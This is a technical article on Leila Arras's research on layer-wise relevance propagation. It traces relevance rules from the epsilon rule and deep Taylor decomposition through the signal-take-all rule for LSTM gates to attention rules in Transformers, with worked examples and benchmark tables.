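# Leila Arras and layer-wise relevance propagation: from recurrent networks to language models

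## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and where Arras joined it

Leila Arras is a doctoral researcher in the explainable AI group of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin and belongs to the graduate school of BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. BIFOLD lists her interests as the inner workings of neural networks and methods that make AI models more transparent, with applications to language and images. Much of her work builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains one prediction of a neural network by dividing the output score among the inputs. Others invented LRP, and she and her co-authors extended it to text in 2016 and to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, in 2017. Later she examined LRP and related methods on Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and helped build tests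 that compare explanations with known answers, such as the image benchmark CLEVR-XAI.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

A trained classifier gives an image or a document one score per class, but the score does not show which pixels or words produced it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to trace the score back to the input. The procedure starts at the output, where the relevance of the class is its score. Each unit then splits its relevance among the units that fed it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives, layer by layer, until the procedure reaches the input. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

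The one fixed requirement is conservation: the relevance entering a layer from above equals the relevance it passes down. The relevances of the inputs then add up to the score,

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_d R_d .$$

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this constraint rather than by a particular algorithm, and they made clear that many different methods can satisfy it. For example, one could divide a linear classifier's score among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares would add up to the score, but every input would get the same sign as the score, including those that pushed it in the opposite direction. An LRP explanation therefore depends largely on the local rule for splitting each unit's relevance.

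For a weighted sum, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and the unit adds a bias $b_j$, a constant learned in training, to reach $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j ,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero (and the sign of zero counts as positive).

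A unit with contributions 3 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 has an output of 2.5, which is also its relevance if it is the network's output unit. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the rule gives 3 to one input and −1 to the other, and the bias keeps 0.5. The inputs together receive only 2, so conservation is exact only if the bias is counted as a recipient. If the unit were deeper in the network and received a relevance of 5 from above, every share would double, to 6, −2 and 1. The stabiliser also absorbs some relevance: $\varepsilon=0.01$ changes almost nothing, while $\varepsilon=2.5$ would halve the inputs' shares to 1.5 and −0.5.

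Bach and colleagues also gave an alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two factors that sum to 1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only the positive contributions count. Neither rule needs the derivative of the unit's activation function, so both work even where that function is discontinuous. But both require a sum, so neither applies to a product of two units, as in the gates of a recurrent network. Arras's signal-take-all rule of 2017 handles such products.

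### Gradient×Input and the perturbation test

A much simpler explanation method, Gradient×Input, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, it gives the same result as the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$. To see why, suppose the relevance of an active unit equals its output times the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$, which holds at the top, where the derivative is 1. The unit's output is $z_j$, so the denominator of the rule cancels and input $i$ receives $x_iw_{ij}\,\partial f/\partial x_j$. Summing over all units $j$ gives $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ by the chain rule, so the property also holds one layer down. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit the observation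 to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016). LRP can therefore offer more than Gradient×Input only through another rule, the treatment of biases, or layers that are not plain weighted sums.

The early LRP papers usually compare LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative and leaves out the feature's value. For a linear classifier, the score is $w_i^2$, whatever the image contains. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) objects that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present.

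Bach and colleagues tested the quality of relevances by removing inputs in order of relevance and measuring how much the prediction changed, which later work calls a perturbation test. They used images of handwritten digits with pixel values between −1 and 1, and flipped pixels by reversing their sign. The score of the true digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they flipped pixels with relevance near zero. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels of a 3, it turned into an 8.

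They had considered checking the heatmaps against an outline of the digit but decided against it because blank pixels can be real evidence. For example, the open top of a 4 helps distinguish it from a 9. They also pointed out that the perturbation test requires someone to choose what replaces the removed input, which is difficult because a grey box that hides a flower well would hide a grey road badly.

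### Deep Taylor decomposition

The choice among possible rules had been mainly heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a derivation. (The journal version of 2017, by Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, has the same five authors; Sebastian Bach now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin.)

They began from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a reference point. As reference they chose a root point $\tilde x$, an input for which the score is zero. For a photograph of a building, that might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The score is then approximately

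$$f(x)\approx\sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_p-\tilde x_p),$$

and each of these first-order terms is the relevance of one pixel. The method drops the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once. For a whole deep network a good root point is slow to find, and the search may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It treats the unit's relevance as a function of the layer just below, finds a root for that small function, and repeats the step further down.

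The rule depends on where one searches for the root. Take the earlier unit without its bias, so that its output is 2, and suppose its inputs come from ReLU units, so that they cannot be negative. Montavon and colleagues keep the input with the negative weight fixed and shrink the other until its contribution drops from 3 to 1 and the output reaches zero. The input that changed receives all the relevance, 2, and the fixed input receives none. This is the z⁺-rule, which for positive inputs is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. If inputs can take any value, choosing the nearest root gives a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, and restricting the search to that range gives another rule for the first layer.

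The epsilon rule, with its shares of 3 and −1, fits less well. It corresponds to taking zero as the reference point, which Sixt and Landgraf note is not in general a valid root.

The derivation also assumes that the units are ReLUs with zero or negative biases, which are meant to guarantee a root. In deeper layers, it assumes that the factor through which higher layers influence a unit's relevance stays roughly constant as the unit's inputs change. It also allows no negative values in the heatmap, and so assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the class. Large trained networks do have positive biases, and for those Montavon and colleagues treated the bias as one more neuron that receives a share of the relevance.

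Sixt and Landgraf, of the Freie Universität Berlin, criticized the theory itself. They proved that if each layer's root stays fixed under small changes of the layer's input, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. With zero as the root, that is Gradient×Input again. If the root moves with the input, the result also depends on how it moves. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. They also computed roots for 1,000 random inputs to a small network and checked whether the gradient at the root matched the gradient at the input, as the expansion always requires. For one of the rules, it matched in 38.7 per cent of cases. The network had three layers and random, untrained weights, which is enough for a counterexample but is weak evidence of the size of the problem in a trained classifier. Sixt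 and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in more complex networks, because the number of regions with a constant gradient grows exponentially with depth.

In 2020, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed that under some rules, including the z⁺-rule, randomising a network's last layer does not change the heatmap. Arras, Osman and Samek, who had found that z⁺-rule heatmaps highlighted the right objects in CLEVR-XAI, replied that the effect might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf tested this suggestion by training the same type of network and comparing 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed visibly with the question but hardly at all with the answer being explained.

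The criticism seems fair for the z⁺-rule, and the reply came before the 2022 proofs, so it does not address them. But the insensitivity comes from multiplying many matrices that have only positive entries, and the epsilon rule, which Arras used for text, keeps the negative entries.

### The first papers on text

Arras, who did not co-write either founding paper, joined with *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), which applied LRP to natural language processing for the first time. Two Berlin groups wrote it. Arras and Wojciech Samek were at Fraunhofer HHI, and Franziska Horn, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller were at the Technische Universität Berlin. Müller also held a post at Korea University. Samek, Montavon and Müller had all co-written the 2015 papers, and they remained her main collaborators. Of the eleven publications from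 2016 to 2023 on her Fraunhofer HHI page, Samek co-wrote all eleven, Müller six, Montavon five, and Ahmed Osman, her partner on CLEVR-XAI, four.

The 2016 experiment used 20Newsgroups, a collection of newsgroup posts on twenty topics, with 11,314 documents for training and 7,532 for testing. The classifier, a convolutional network, represented each word by a ready-made vector of 300 numbers, slid 800 filters over pairs of neighbouring words, kept each filter's highest response in the document, and computed the topic scores from those responses. It classified 80.19 per cent of the test documents correctly.

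LRP assigns relevance to each of a word's 300 numbers, and Arras and colleagues summed these relevances to get one signed value per word. They used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0.01$, but spread the bias and the stabiliser equally over the inputs. In the worked example, this turns 3 and −1 into 3.25 and −0.75, and no relevance is lost. Where the network keeps only the highest response, the word position that produced it receives all the relevance.

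For the perturbation test, they deleted words by setting their vectors to zero, using the 4,963 test documents with at least 100 words. In documents that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first, and accuracy fell faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis or random deletion. In misclassified documents, they computed relevance for the true topic and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy rose with LRP because the words with negative relevance had counted against the true topic. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. Its scores are never negative, so the lowest ones mark words that have little effect on the classification.

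These results are clear, but neither this paper nor its successor compared LRP with Gradient×Input. The network consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and a maximum, so by the argument above the two methods should agree on it apart from the stabiliser and the shared bias, and Gradient×Input might well have matched LRP's results. The deletion curves do establish that a word's signed contribution is a better guide than the steepness of the score.

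Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, repeated the tests on three convolutional networks, with filters spanning one, two or three words, and added a linear support vector machine (SVM). The SVM represents a document only as weighted counts of its words, from a vocabulary of 70,631. Each word's LRP relevance in the SVM is the word's weight times its input value, plus an equal share of the bias. LRP again produced the steepest curves on all three networks, including in a new experiment that started from misclassified documents and deleted the words most relevant to the wrong topic.

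LRP and sensitivity analysis agree on the most relevant word more often than the curves might suggest. In 1,165 documents from three topics, they picked the same word 81.9 per cent of the time. They picked the same top two words in 42.6 per cent of documents and the same top four in 4.0 per cent.

The SVM was about as accurate as the networks, but the words it relied on make less sense to a human reader. In a post about space travel, "the", "is" and "of" had large relevances for the topic of medicine, while "sickness" counted as evidence against medicine. The name "henry" was among the SVM's strongest words for space, and 79.1 per cent of its 201 occurrences in the training data came from the space newsgroup. The SVM ignored "weightlessness", which never occurs in the training data, whereas the network recognised it from its word vector.

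To measure this difference, Arras and colleagues built a summary vector for each document from its words, weighted by relevance. They classified half of these vectors by their nearest neighbours in the other half, over ten random splits, and called the best average accuracy the explanatory power index. They could not use deletion for this comparison because removing a word count is a different operation from setting a vector to zero.

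| Classifier | Test accuracy | Index with LRP | Index with sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 80.10% | 0.7978 | 0.7837 |
| Network, one-word filters | 79.79% | 0.8045 | 0.7924 |
| Network, two-word filters | 80.19% | 0.8076 | 0.7993 |
| Network, three-word filters | 79.75% | 0.8034 | 0.7931 |

Weighting the same word vectors by a standard measure of word frequency instead of relevance gave 0.6816, so relevance clearly helps. The best network and the SVM differ by about one percentage point, which is significant only at the 0.10 level. The index also calls for caution because the relevances refer to the topic the classifier predicted. Each summary vector therefore probably carries some trace of that prediction, and the index values are in fact close to the classifiers' own accuracy. The index is a better measure of how useful the weighted words are than of how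 faithfully they reflect the network's computation.

The 2016 paper named recurrent models as a next step. By June 2017, Arras, Montavon, Müller and Samek had run the same deletion test on a recurrent model in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017).

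## A rule for gates in recurrent networks

The recurrent model in that 2017 paper was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory in its cells. At step $t$, each cell updates its memory $c_t$ and produces an output $h_t$:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

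The cell computes new content, the candidate $\tilde c_t$, from the current input and the previous outputs, usually with a tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are weighted sums of the same quantities, passed through a sigmoid that keeps them between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory the cell keeps, how much new content it adds and how much of the result it outputs.

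The epsilon rule covers the weighted sums in this cell but not the three products of a gate and a signal. In a product $p=gs$, setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so there is an equally good case for assigning all the relevance to either factor. Gradient×Input in effect assigns all of it to both. By the chain rule, $s\,\partial f/\partial s$ and $g\,\partial f/\partial g$ both equal $p\,\partial f/\partial p$, so the two factors together receive twice the relevance of the product, which violates conservation.

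### The signal-take-all rule

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* resolves the problem by giving everything to the signal:

$$R_g=0,\qquad R_s=R_p .$$

The gate receives no relevance because it has already had its effect when the network computed its output. Suppose the candidate is 0.8, the input gate is 0.1 and the surviving old memory is 0.92. The new memory is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.92 = 1, and the epsilon rule gives the product of gate and candidate 8 per cent of the cell's relevance. With the gate fully open, the same candidate would receive 0.8/1.72, or about 47 per cent. The gate's value therefore determines how much relevance reaches the product. In effect, the gate rule treats the gate as a weight that changes from step to step.

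Arras and her co-authors tried the rule on a bidirectional LSTM that another group had trained to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3 per cent of full sentences correctly. The researchers repeated the two deletion tests from 2016 on the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, deleting up to five words from each, and LRP again did better than both sensitivity analysis and random deletion.

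Over the whole test set, the words with the highest LRP relevance for the class "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", whereas sensitivity analysis ranked "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" near the top. The relevance LRP gave to a negation depended on what followed it. For the class "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" counted against the class, while the "n't" before "worth waiting for" counted in its favour.

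Sensitivity analysis is a weak baseline, however, and the paper tested no other rule for products. It showed that signal-take-all gives usable explanations, but another rule might have worked as well.

### Three other rules

Two other groups needed a rule for products at about the same time. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a gated network that translates Chinese into English. They divided a product's relevance among its factors in proportion to their values, as if the network had added the factors. They gave no argument for this choice and examined the results only through case studies, such as one of a translation that repeats "the history of".

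In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) turn instead to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and focus on tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. They train an LSTM to predict the final reward from the whole sequence of states and actions, then distribute that prediction over the steps. They consider LRP as one of three ways to do this, but prefer to use the differences between successive predictions.

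Their appendix first gives the equal-split rule for products, but they prefer a proportional rule. To derive it, they expand the product $x_1x_2$ of two positive factors around the point $(a,a)$. The first-order terms are $a(x_1-a)$ and $a(x_2-a)$, and their ratio approaches $x_1:x_2$ as $a$ shrinks to zero. In practice, they first rescale each factor to the range from 0 to 1. The derivation is weak because the terms themselves also shrink to zero, so their ratio suggests how to divide the relevance, but they no longer account for the relevance being divided.

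The Berlin and Linz groups then collaborated on a book chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), with Arras and Arjona-Medina as equal first authors. The chapter compares the three existing rules with a fourth that uses absolute values, for which it cites no earlier source. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The last column shows how each rule divides a relevance of 0.6 between the gate and the signal when $z_g=1$ and $z_s=-0.5$.

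| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 0.6 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | 1.2 and −0.6 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Equal-split | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.3 and 0.3 |

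All four rules conserve relevance, since each pair of shares adds up to 0.6. But the proportional rule gives the gate twice the available relevance and makes the signal's share negative, which turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. Using the factors themselves, as Ding and colleagues do, gives more extreme shares here. The factors are about 0.73 and −0.46, and the shares become 1.63 and −1.03. If $z_s$ were −0.99, the denominator in the proportional rule would be 0.01 and the shares would be 60 and −59.4. Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

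### The deep Taylor argument

The 2017 paper had justified signal-take-all by intuition. The chapter adds a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition, which expands a unit's relevance around a point where that relevance is zero. It models the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R_p(z_g,z_s)=\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c_p ,$$

where $c_p$ is a constant that makes the model agree with the actual relevance at the observed point. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where $z_s=0$. The nearest such point leaves the gate alone and moves the signal to zero. At that root, $(z_g,0)$, the two first-order terms are

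$$R_g=\mathrm{sigm}'(z_g)\cdot\tanh(0)\cdot c_p\cdot(z_g-z_g)=0,$$

$$R_s=\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh'(0)\cdot c_p\cdot(z_s-0)=\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\cdot z_s\cdot c_p .$$

The gate's term would vanish at any other root too, because $z_s=0$ at every root and so the term contains the factor $\tanh(0)$. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of root, and the freedom to make that choice was the main weakness that Sixt and Landgraf later found in the general theory. The argument still depends on that theory's assumption that $c_p$ stays constant as the signal moves to zero.

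If the signal is linear or passes through a ReLU, the signal's term equals the entire relevance and the decomposition is exact. With tanh, the decomposition is only approximate, because the term contains $z_s$ where the relevance contains $\tanh(z_s)$. The term is about 8 per cent too large at $z_s=-0.5$ and more than twice the relevance at $z_s=2$. Signal-take-all still assigns exactly $R_p$ to the signal. For a standard LSTM, the Taylor expansion therefore justifies giving the gate no relevance, and conservation determines how much the signal receives.

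The chapter also applies the rule across time steps, for a simplified cell whose candidate depends only on the current input. Content that entered the memory at an earlier step receives relevance in proportion to its value multiplied by all the forget gates since then. With forget gates of 0.9, content from twenty steps back keeps about 12 per cent of its original weight. That seems right, since its contribution to the memory has shrunk by the same factor.

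### Deleting words and adding numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested all four rules, along with other methods, in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. In one test, word deletion, they used the same film-review network and removed up to three words from each of the same 1,849 sentences. They rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and a form of occlusion scores 100. This form of occlusion removes each word in turn and takes the drop in the class probability as the word's relevance. It is a demanding reference because it is almost the same operation as the test.

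Nobody knows the correct relevance of a word in a film review, so Arras and her colleagues also built two arithmetic tasks for which the correct relevance is known. The network receives a sequence of numbers, two of which are in a separate input channel, and must either add those two or subtract the second from the first, depending on the task. An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can learn either task. They trained 50 such models per task on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers, then explained predictions for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers.

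When the network adds two numbers, the relevance of each should rise and fall with the number itself, giving a correlation of 100 per cent. When it subtracts, the correlation for the second number should be −100 per cent. The table gives the deletion scores and the average correlations for the first and second number. Its occlusion row uses differences in the network's output score instead of its probability. Contextual decomposition, a method by Murdoch and colleagues, splits the LSTM's state into what a chosen word contributed and what the rest of the input contributed.

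| Method | Deletion, most relevant first | Deletion, least relevant first | Addition (%) | Subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 | 99.995 and 99.995 | 98.5 and −99.3 |
| Equal-split | −3 | 3 | 29.0 and 51.5 | 7.7 and −28.9 |
| Absolute-value | −1 | −1 | 7.0 and 12.4 | 1.2 and −23.0 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 | 0.8 and 10.1 | 3.1 and −8.4 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 | 99.960 and 99.954 | 97.9 and −98.8 |
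| Occlusion | 96 | 50 | 99.990 and 99.990 | 99.0 and −69.0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 | 99.997 and 99.997 | −25.9 and −50.0 |

Signal-take-all is clearly the best of the four LRP rules. The other three perform close to random deletion on the reviews and fail both arithmetic tasks. The equal-split rule placed only 54 per cent of the relevance (in absolute value) on the two numbers that mattered in addition and 42 per cent in subtraction, while signal-take-all placed over 99 per cent there in both. The likely cause is that the gates receive every number in the sequence, so any relevance that enters a gate can end up on numbers the network was supposed to ignore.

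Gradient×Input passes both arithmetic tasks even though it sends relevance through the gates. This may be because a gate that is nearly open or nearly shut has a derivative close to zero, so little relevance gets through. LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, so a small derivative would not reduce it. But signal-take-all did clearly better than Gradient×Input on the film reviews, which is the best evidence in the paper that LRP has an advantage on an LSTM.

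Arras and colleagues present the arithmetic tasks as a necessary but not sufficient check. Addition is easier than subtraction because the order of the numbers does not matter, and occlusion and contextual decomposition pass the addition task but fail subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the network never saw, during training, a sequence with one of the two numbers missing.

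### When a gate carries information

The one-cell network also suits signal-take-all rather well, because its numbers have to enter through the candidate and the gates are left to select them. In the chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the rule's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and they suggest that such a network may also store the numbers' values in its gates. The same can happen in an addition task if all the numbers are positive, but the published task used numbers of both signs.

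Their reinforcement learning example shows the failure more directly. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can pick up a Moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the Moneybag count toward the reward, which comes at the end of the episode. The authors trained an LSTM to predict the reward and used LRP to trace the prediction back to individual steps. With signal-take-all, LRP assigned relevance to the coins but none to the Moneybag.

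The network stored the fact that the agent had the Moneybag, and this opened the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The rule gave the Moneybag no relevance because its whole effect went through this gate, and the rule assigns zero to gates. The proportional and equal-split rules did give relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a little relevance stayed in the cell at the first step.

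This experiment used a modified LSTM with no forget or output gates and with a sigmoid in place of the candidate's tanh. Both factors of the product are then positive and cannot cancel, which removes the proportional rule's worst problem. The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all also fails in such a cell, because the signal never reaches zero. The chapter illustrates the result with individual episodes and does not measure whether an agent learns faster from one rule than from another. Still, the Moneybag plainly matters to the reward, so an explanation that leaves it out is wrong for assigning credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a network may use its gates while the gates get no relevance.

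So the choice of rule depends on what information a network's gates carry. Relevance sent to the gates is noise if they only select what passes through, as in the arithmetic tasks, but if they carry a condition such as "the agent has the Moneybag", an explanation that leaves them out misses a cause. One would expect some of both in a large trained network, and none of the four rules adapts to the difference.

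### Use by other researchers and in flood images

Poerner, Roth and Schütze, working in Munich, ran the first extensive outside test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018). They used signal-take-all and adapted Arras's published code. Earlier experiments by Ancona and colleagues had suggested that LRP works badly on LSTMs when gates are involved. Arras and her co-authors consider those experiments inconclusive because Ancona's group used the ordinary gradient to pass relevance through products, which broke conservation.

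In one test, Poerner and colleagues joined sentences from different documents and checked whether the most relevant word came from a document of the predicted class. In another, a network read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and they checked whether the most relevant word was the verb's subject. When the prediction was correct, LRP identified the subject in 86 to 91 per cent of cases across four types of recurrent network, compared with 56 to 81 per cent for Gradient×Input and 27 per cent for a random choice.

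The gap was widest on newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. For the LSTM, LRP's top word was one of the marked words 74 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for Gradient×Input. On a convolutional network, the two methods had identical scores in this test and in both stitched-document tests. This supports the suspicion that Gradient×Input would have matched LRP on the similar network in Arras's 2016 paper.

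A new method by Poerner and colleagues, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on short stretches of text, did better than LRP on most of the stitched documents but much worse on verbs. Hiding one word at a time did as well as LRP on the LSTM's verb predictions. Poerner and colleagues still found LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, the most consistent across tasks and networks. They handled gates the same way in both methods and tried no alternative, so their results support LRP combined with signal-take-all but provide little evidence about the rule on its own.

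The rule has also been used for gates outside recurrent networks. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026, with Arras as last author) explains PIDNet, a network that marks flooded areas in drone images. PIDNet processes an image in three branches and merges them in fusion layers, where it multiplies one branch $x$ by a sigmoid of another, $y=x\odot\sigma(g)$, element by element. For these layers, the authors use the signal-take-all rule, $R_x=R_y$ and $R_g=0$, which they credit to the 2017 paper. Their abstract describes this as a "novel redistribution strategy", but the novelty lies in where they apply the rule.

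They argue, as in 2017, that the gate only modulates the signal. This is harder to take for granted when the gate comes from a separate branch that processes the image in its own way, because anything that acts only through the gate will disappear from the explanation, as the Moneybag did. Their tests on PIDNet do not settle the question, because they deleted and inserted internal features in order of relevance only in the last four convolutional layers, after the branches have merged. LRP works backwards from the output and reaches those layers before the gates, so the rule for the gates could not have affected the scores.

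## From gates to attention in Transformers and language models

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. It has no memory cell that carries information from one step to the next. Instead, each position collects information from other positions through attention heads. A head compares the position's query vector with the key vector of every position $i$ that it may read, which gives a score $q_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors $v_i$:

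$$y=\sum_i p_i\,v_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}} .$$

The epsilon rule would cover this sum if the weights were fixed, but the head computes them from the text, as it does the values. Each term is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the value passes, like a gate in an LSTM. Unlike with LSTM gates, raising one weight in a head lowers the others.

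Ding and colleagues had already passed relevance through the attention layer of their translation network in 2017. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the Transformer to measure how much each head matters, so it passed relevance back only as far as the heads, not to the input words.

### Treating the weights as constants

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) begins by examining how Gradient×Input behaves in a Transformer. Montavon and Müller, two of its co-authors, had worked with Arras on the signal-take-all rule and its deep Taylor derivation, though she did not co-author this paper.

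The attention head is one of two components that were found to break the conservation of relevance. The total relevance of a head's inputs differs from that of its output by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. The head computes the scores from those same vectors, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero.

The other component is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. For this layer, Ali and colleagues derived

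$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the layer itself. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the inputs' relevances add up to about a millionth of what the layer received. The reason is that doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, and the sum of the Gradient×Input relevances measures the response to exactly this kind of scaling.

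Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a weighted sum of the values, which receive all the relevance, while the queries and keys receive none. They also hold LayerNorm's divisor constant, so the only operation left is subtracting the mean, which is linear. For the attention weights, they cite the 2019 chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* and write that the strategy was "justified theoretically for LSTM blocks". This is direct evidence that Arras's work on gates influenced the treatment of attention.

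The deep Taylor argument carries over to a single attention weight and value, because a softmax weight, like a sigmoid gate, never reaches zero. But the weakness from the Moneybag example carries over too. If a word in a question matters only because it directs an attention head to the right sentence, its effect runs through the query, and the rule assigns no relevance to the word for this effect.

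Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. In the activation test, they started with a sentence of placeholders and restored the real tokens, most relevant first. The score is the area under the correct class's probability curve, so higher is better. In the pruning test, they removed the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the output, so lower is better. SST-2 and IMDB are collections of film reviews.

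| Method | SST-2, activation | SST-2, pruning | IMDB, activation | Emotion in tweets, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | .847 | 2.10 | .920 | .652 |
| Attention rule only | .855 | 2.02 | .911 | .675 |
| LayerNorm rule only | .907 | 1.78 | .935 | .735 |
| Both rules | .908 | 1.56 | .939 | .750 |

On SST-2, the LayerNorm rule accounts for almost the whole gain in the activation test. Across all nine datasets, adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule raised the activation score by at most .015, and on IMDB the attention rule alone did worse than Gradient×Input. The attention rule helped more in the pruning test, with an improvement from 1.78 to 1.56 on SST-2. Still, most of the benefit comes from the LayerNorm rule, which does not derive from the LSTM work. It also holds a multiplying factor constant, but the LSTMs that Arras studied had no LayerNorm layer.

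### AttnLRP and the equal split

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected that treating attention weights as constant leaves part of the model unexplained, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys. They worked at Fraunhofer HHI, Arras's institute, and their acknowledgements thank her for "invaluable feedback". They cite only one paper led by Arras, the one on CLEVR-XAI, which is not about product rules.

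AttnLRP instead applies the equal-split rule to each product of a weight and a value. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule in two ways. One uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. If absent factors count as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is introduced. Each factor is last equally often, so all get equal shares.

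The other derivation is a Taylor expansion around the observed input. At that point, each factor's first-order term equals the whole product. The two terms therefore sum to twice the product, and splitting the correction equally leaves each factor with half. Signal-take-all comes from the same theory, but with a reference point where the signal is zero. This illustrates Sixt and Landgraf's complaint that the theory permits too many explanations.

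The weights now have relevance of their own, and AttnLRP needs a rule to pass it through the softmax to the scores:

$$R_{q_i}=q_i\Bigl(R_{p_i}-p_i\sum_k R_{p_k}\Bigr).$$

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. When all $N$ scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a hidden bias that may absorb some of the relevance.

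Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores 1.099 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 2 and −2, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Assume the output's relevance is also 1.

| Recipient | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| Weights | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| Scores, after the softmax | 0 and 0 | 0.41 and 0 |

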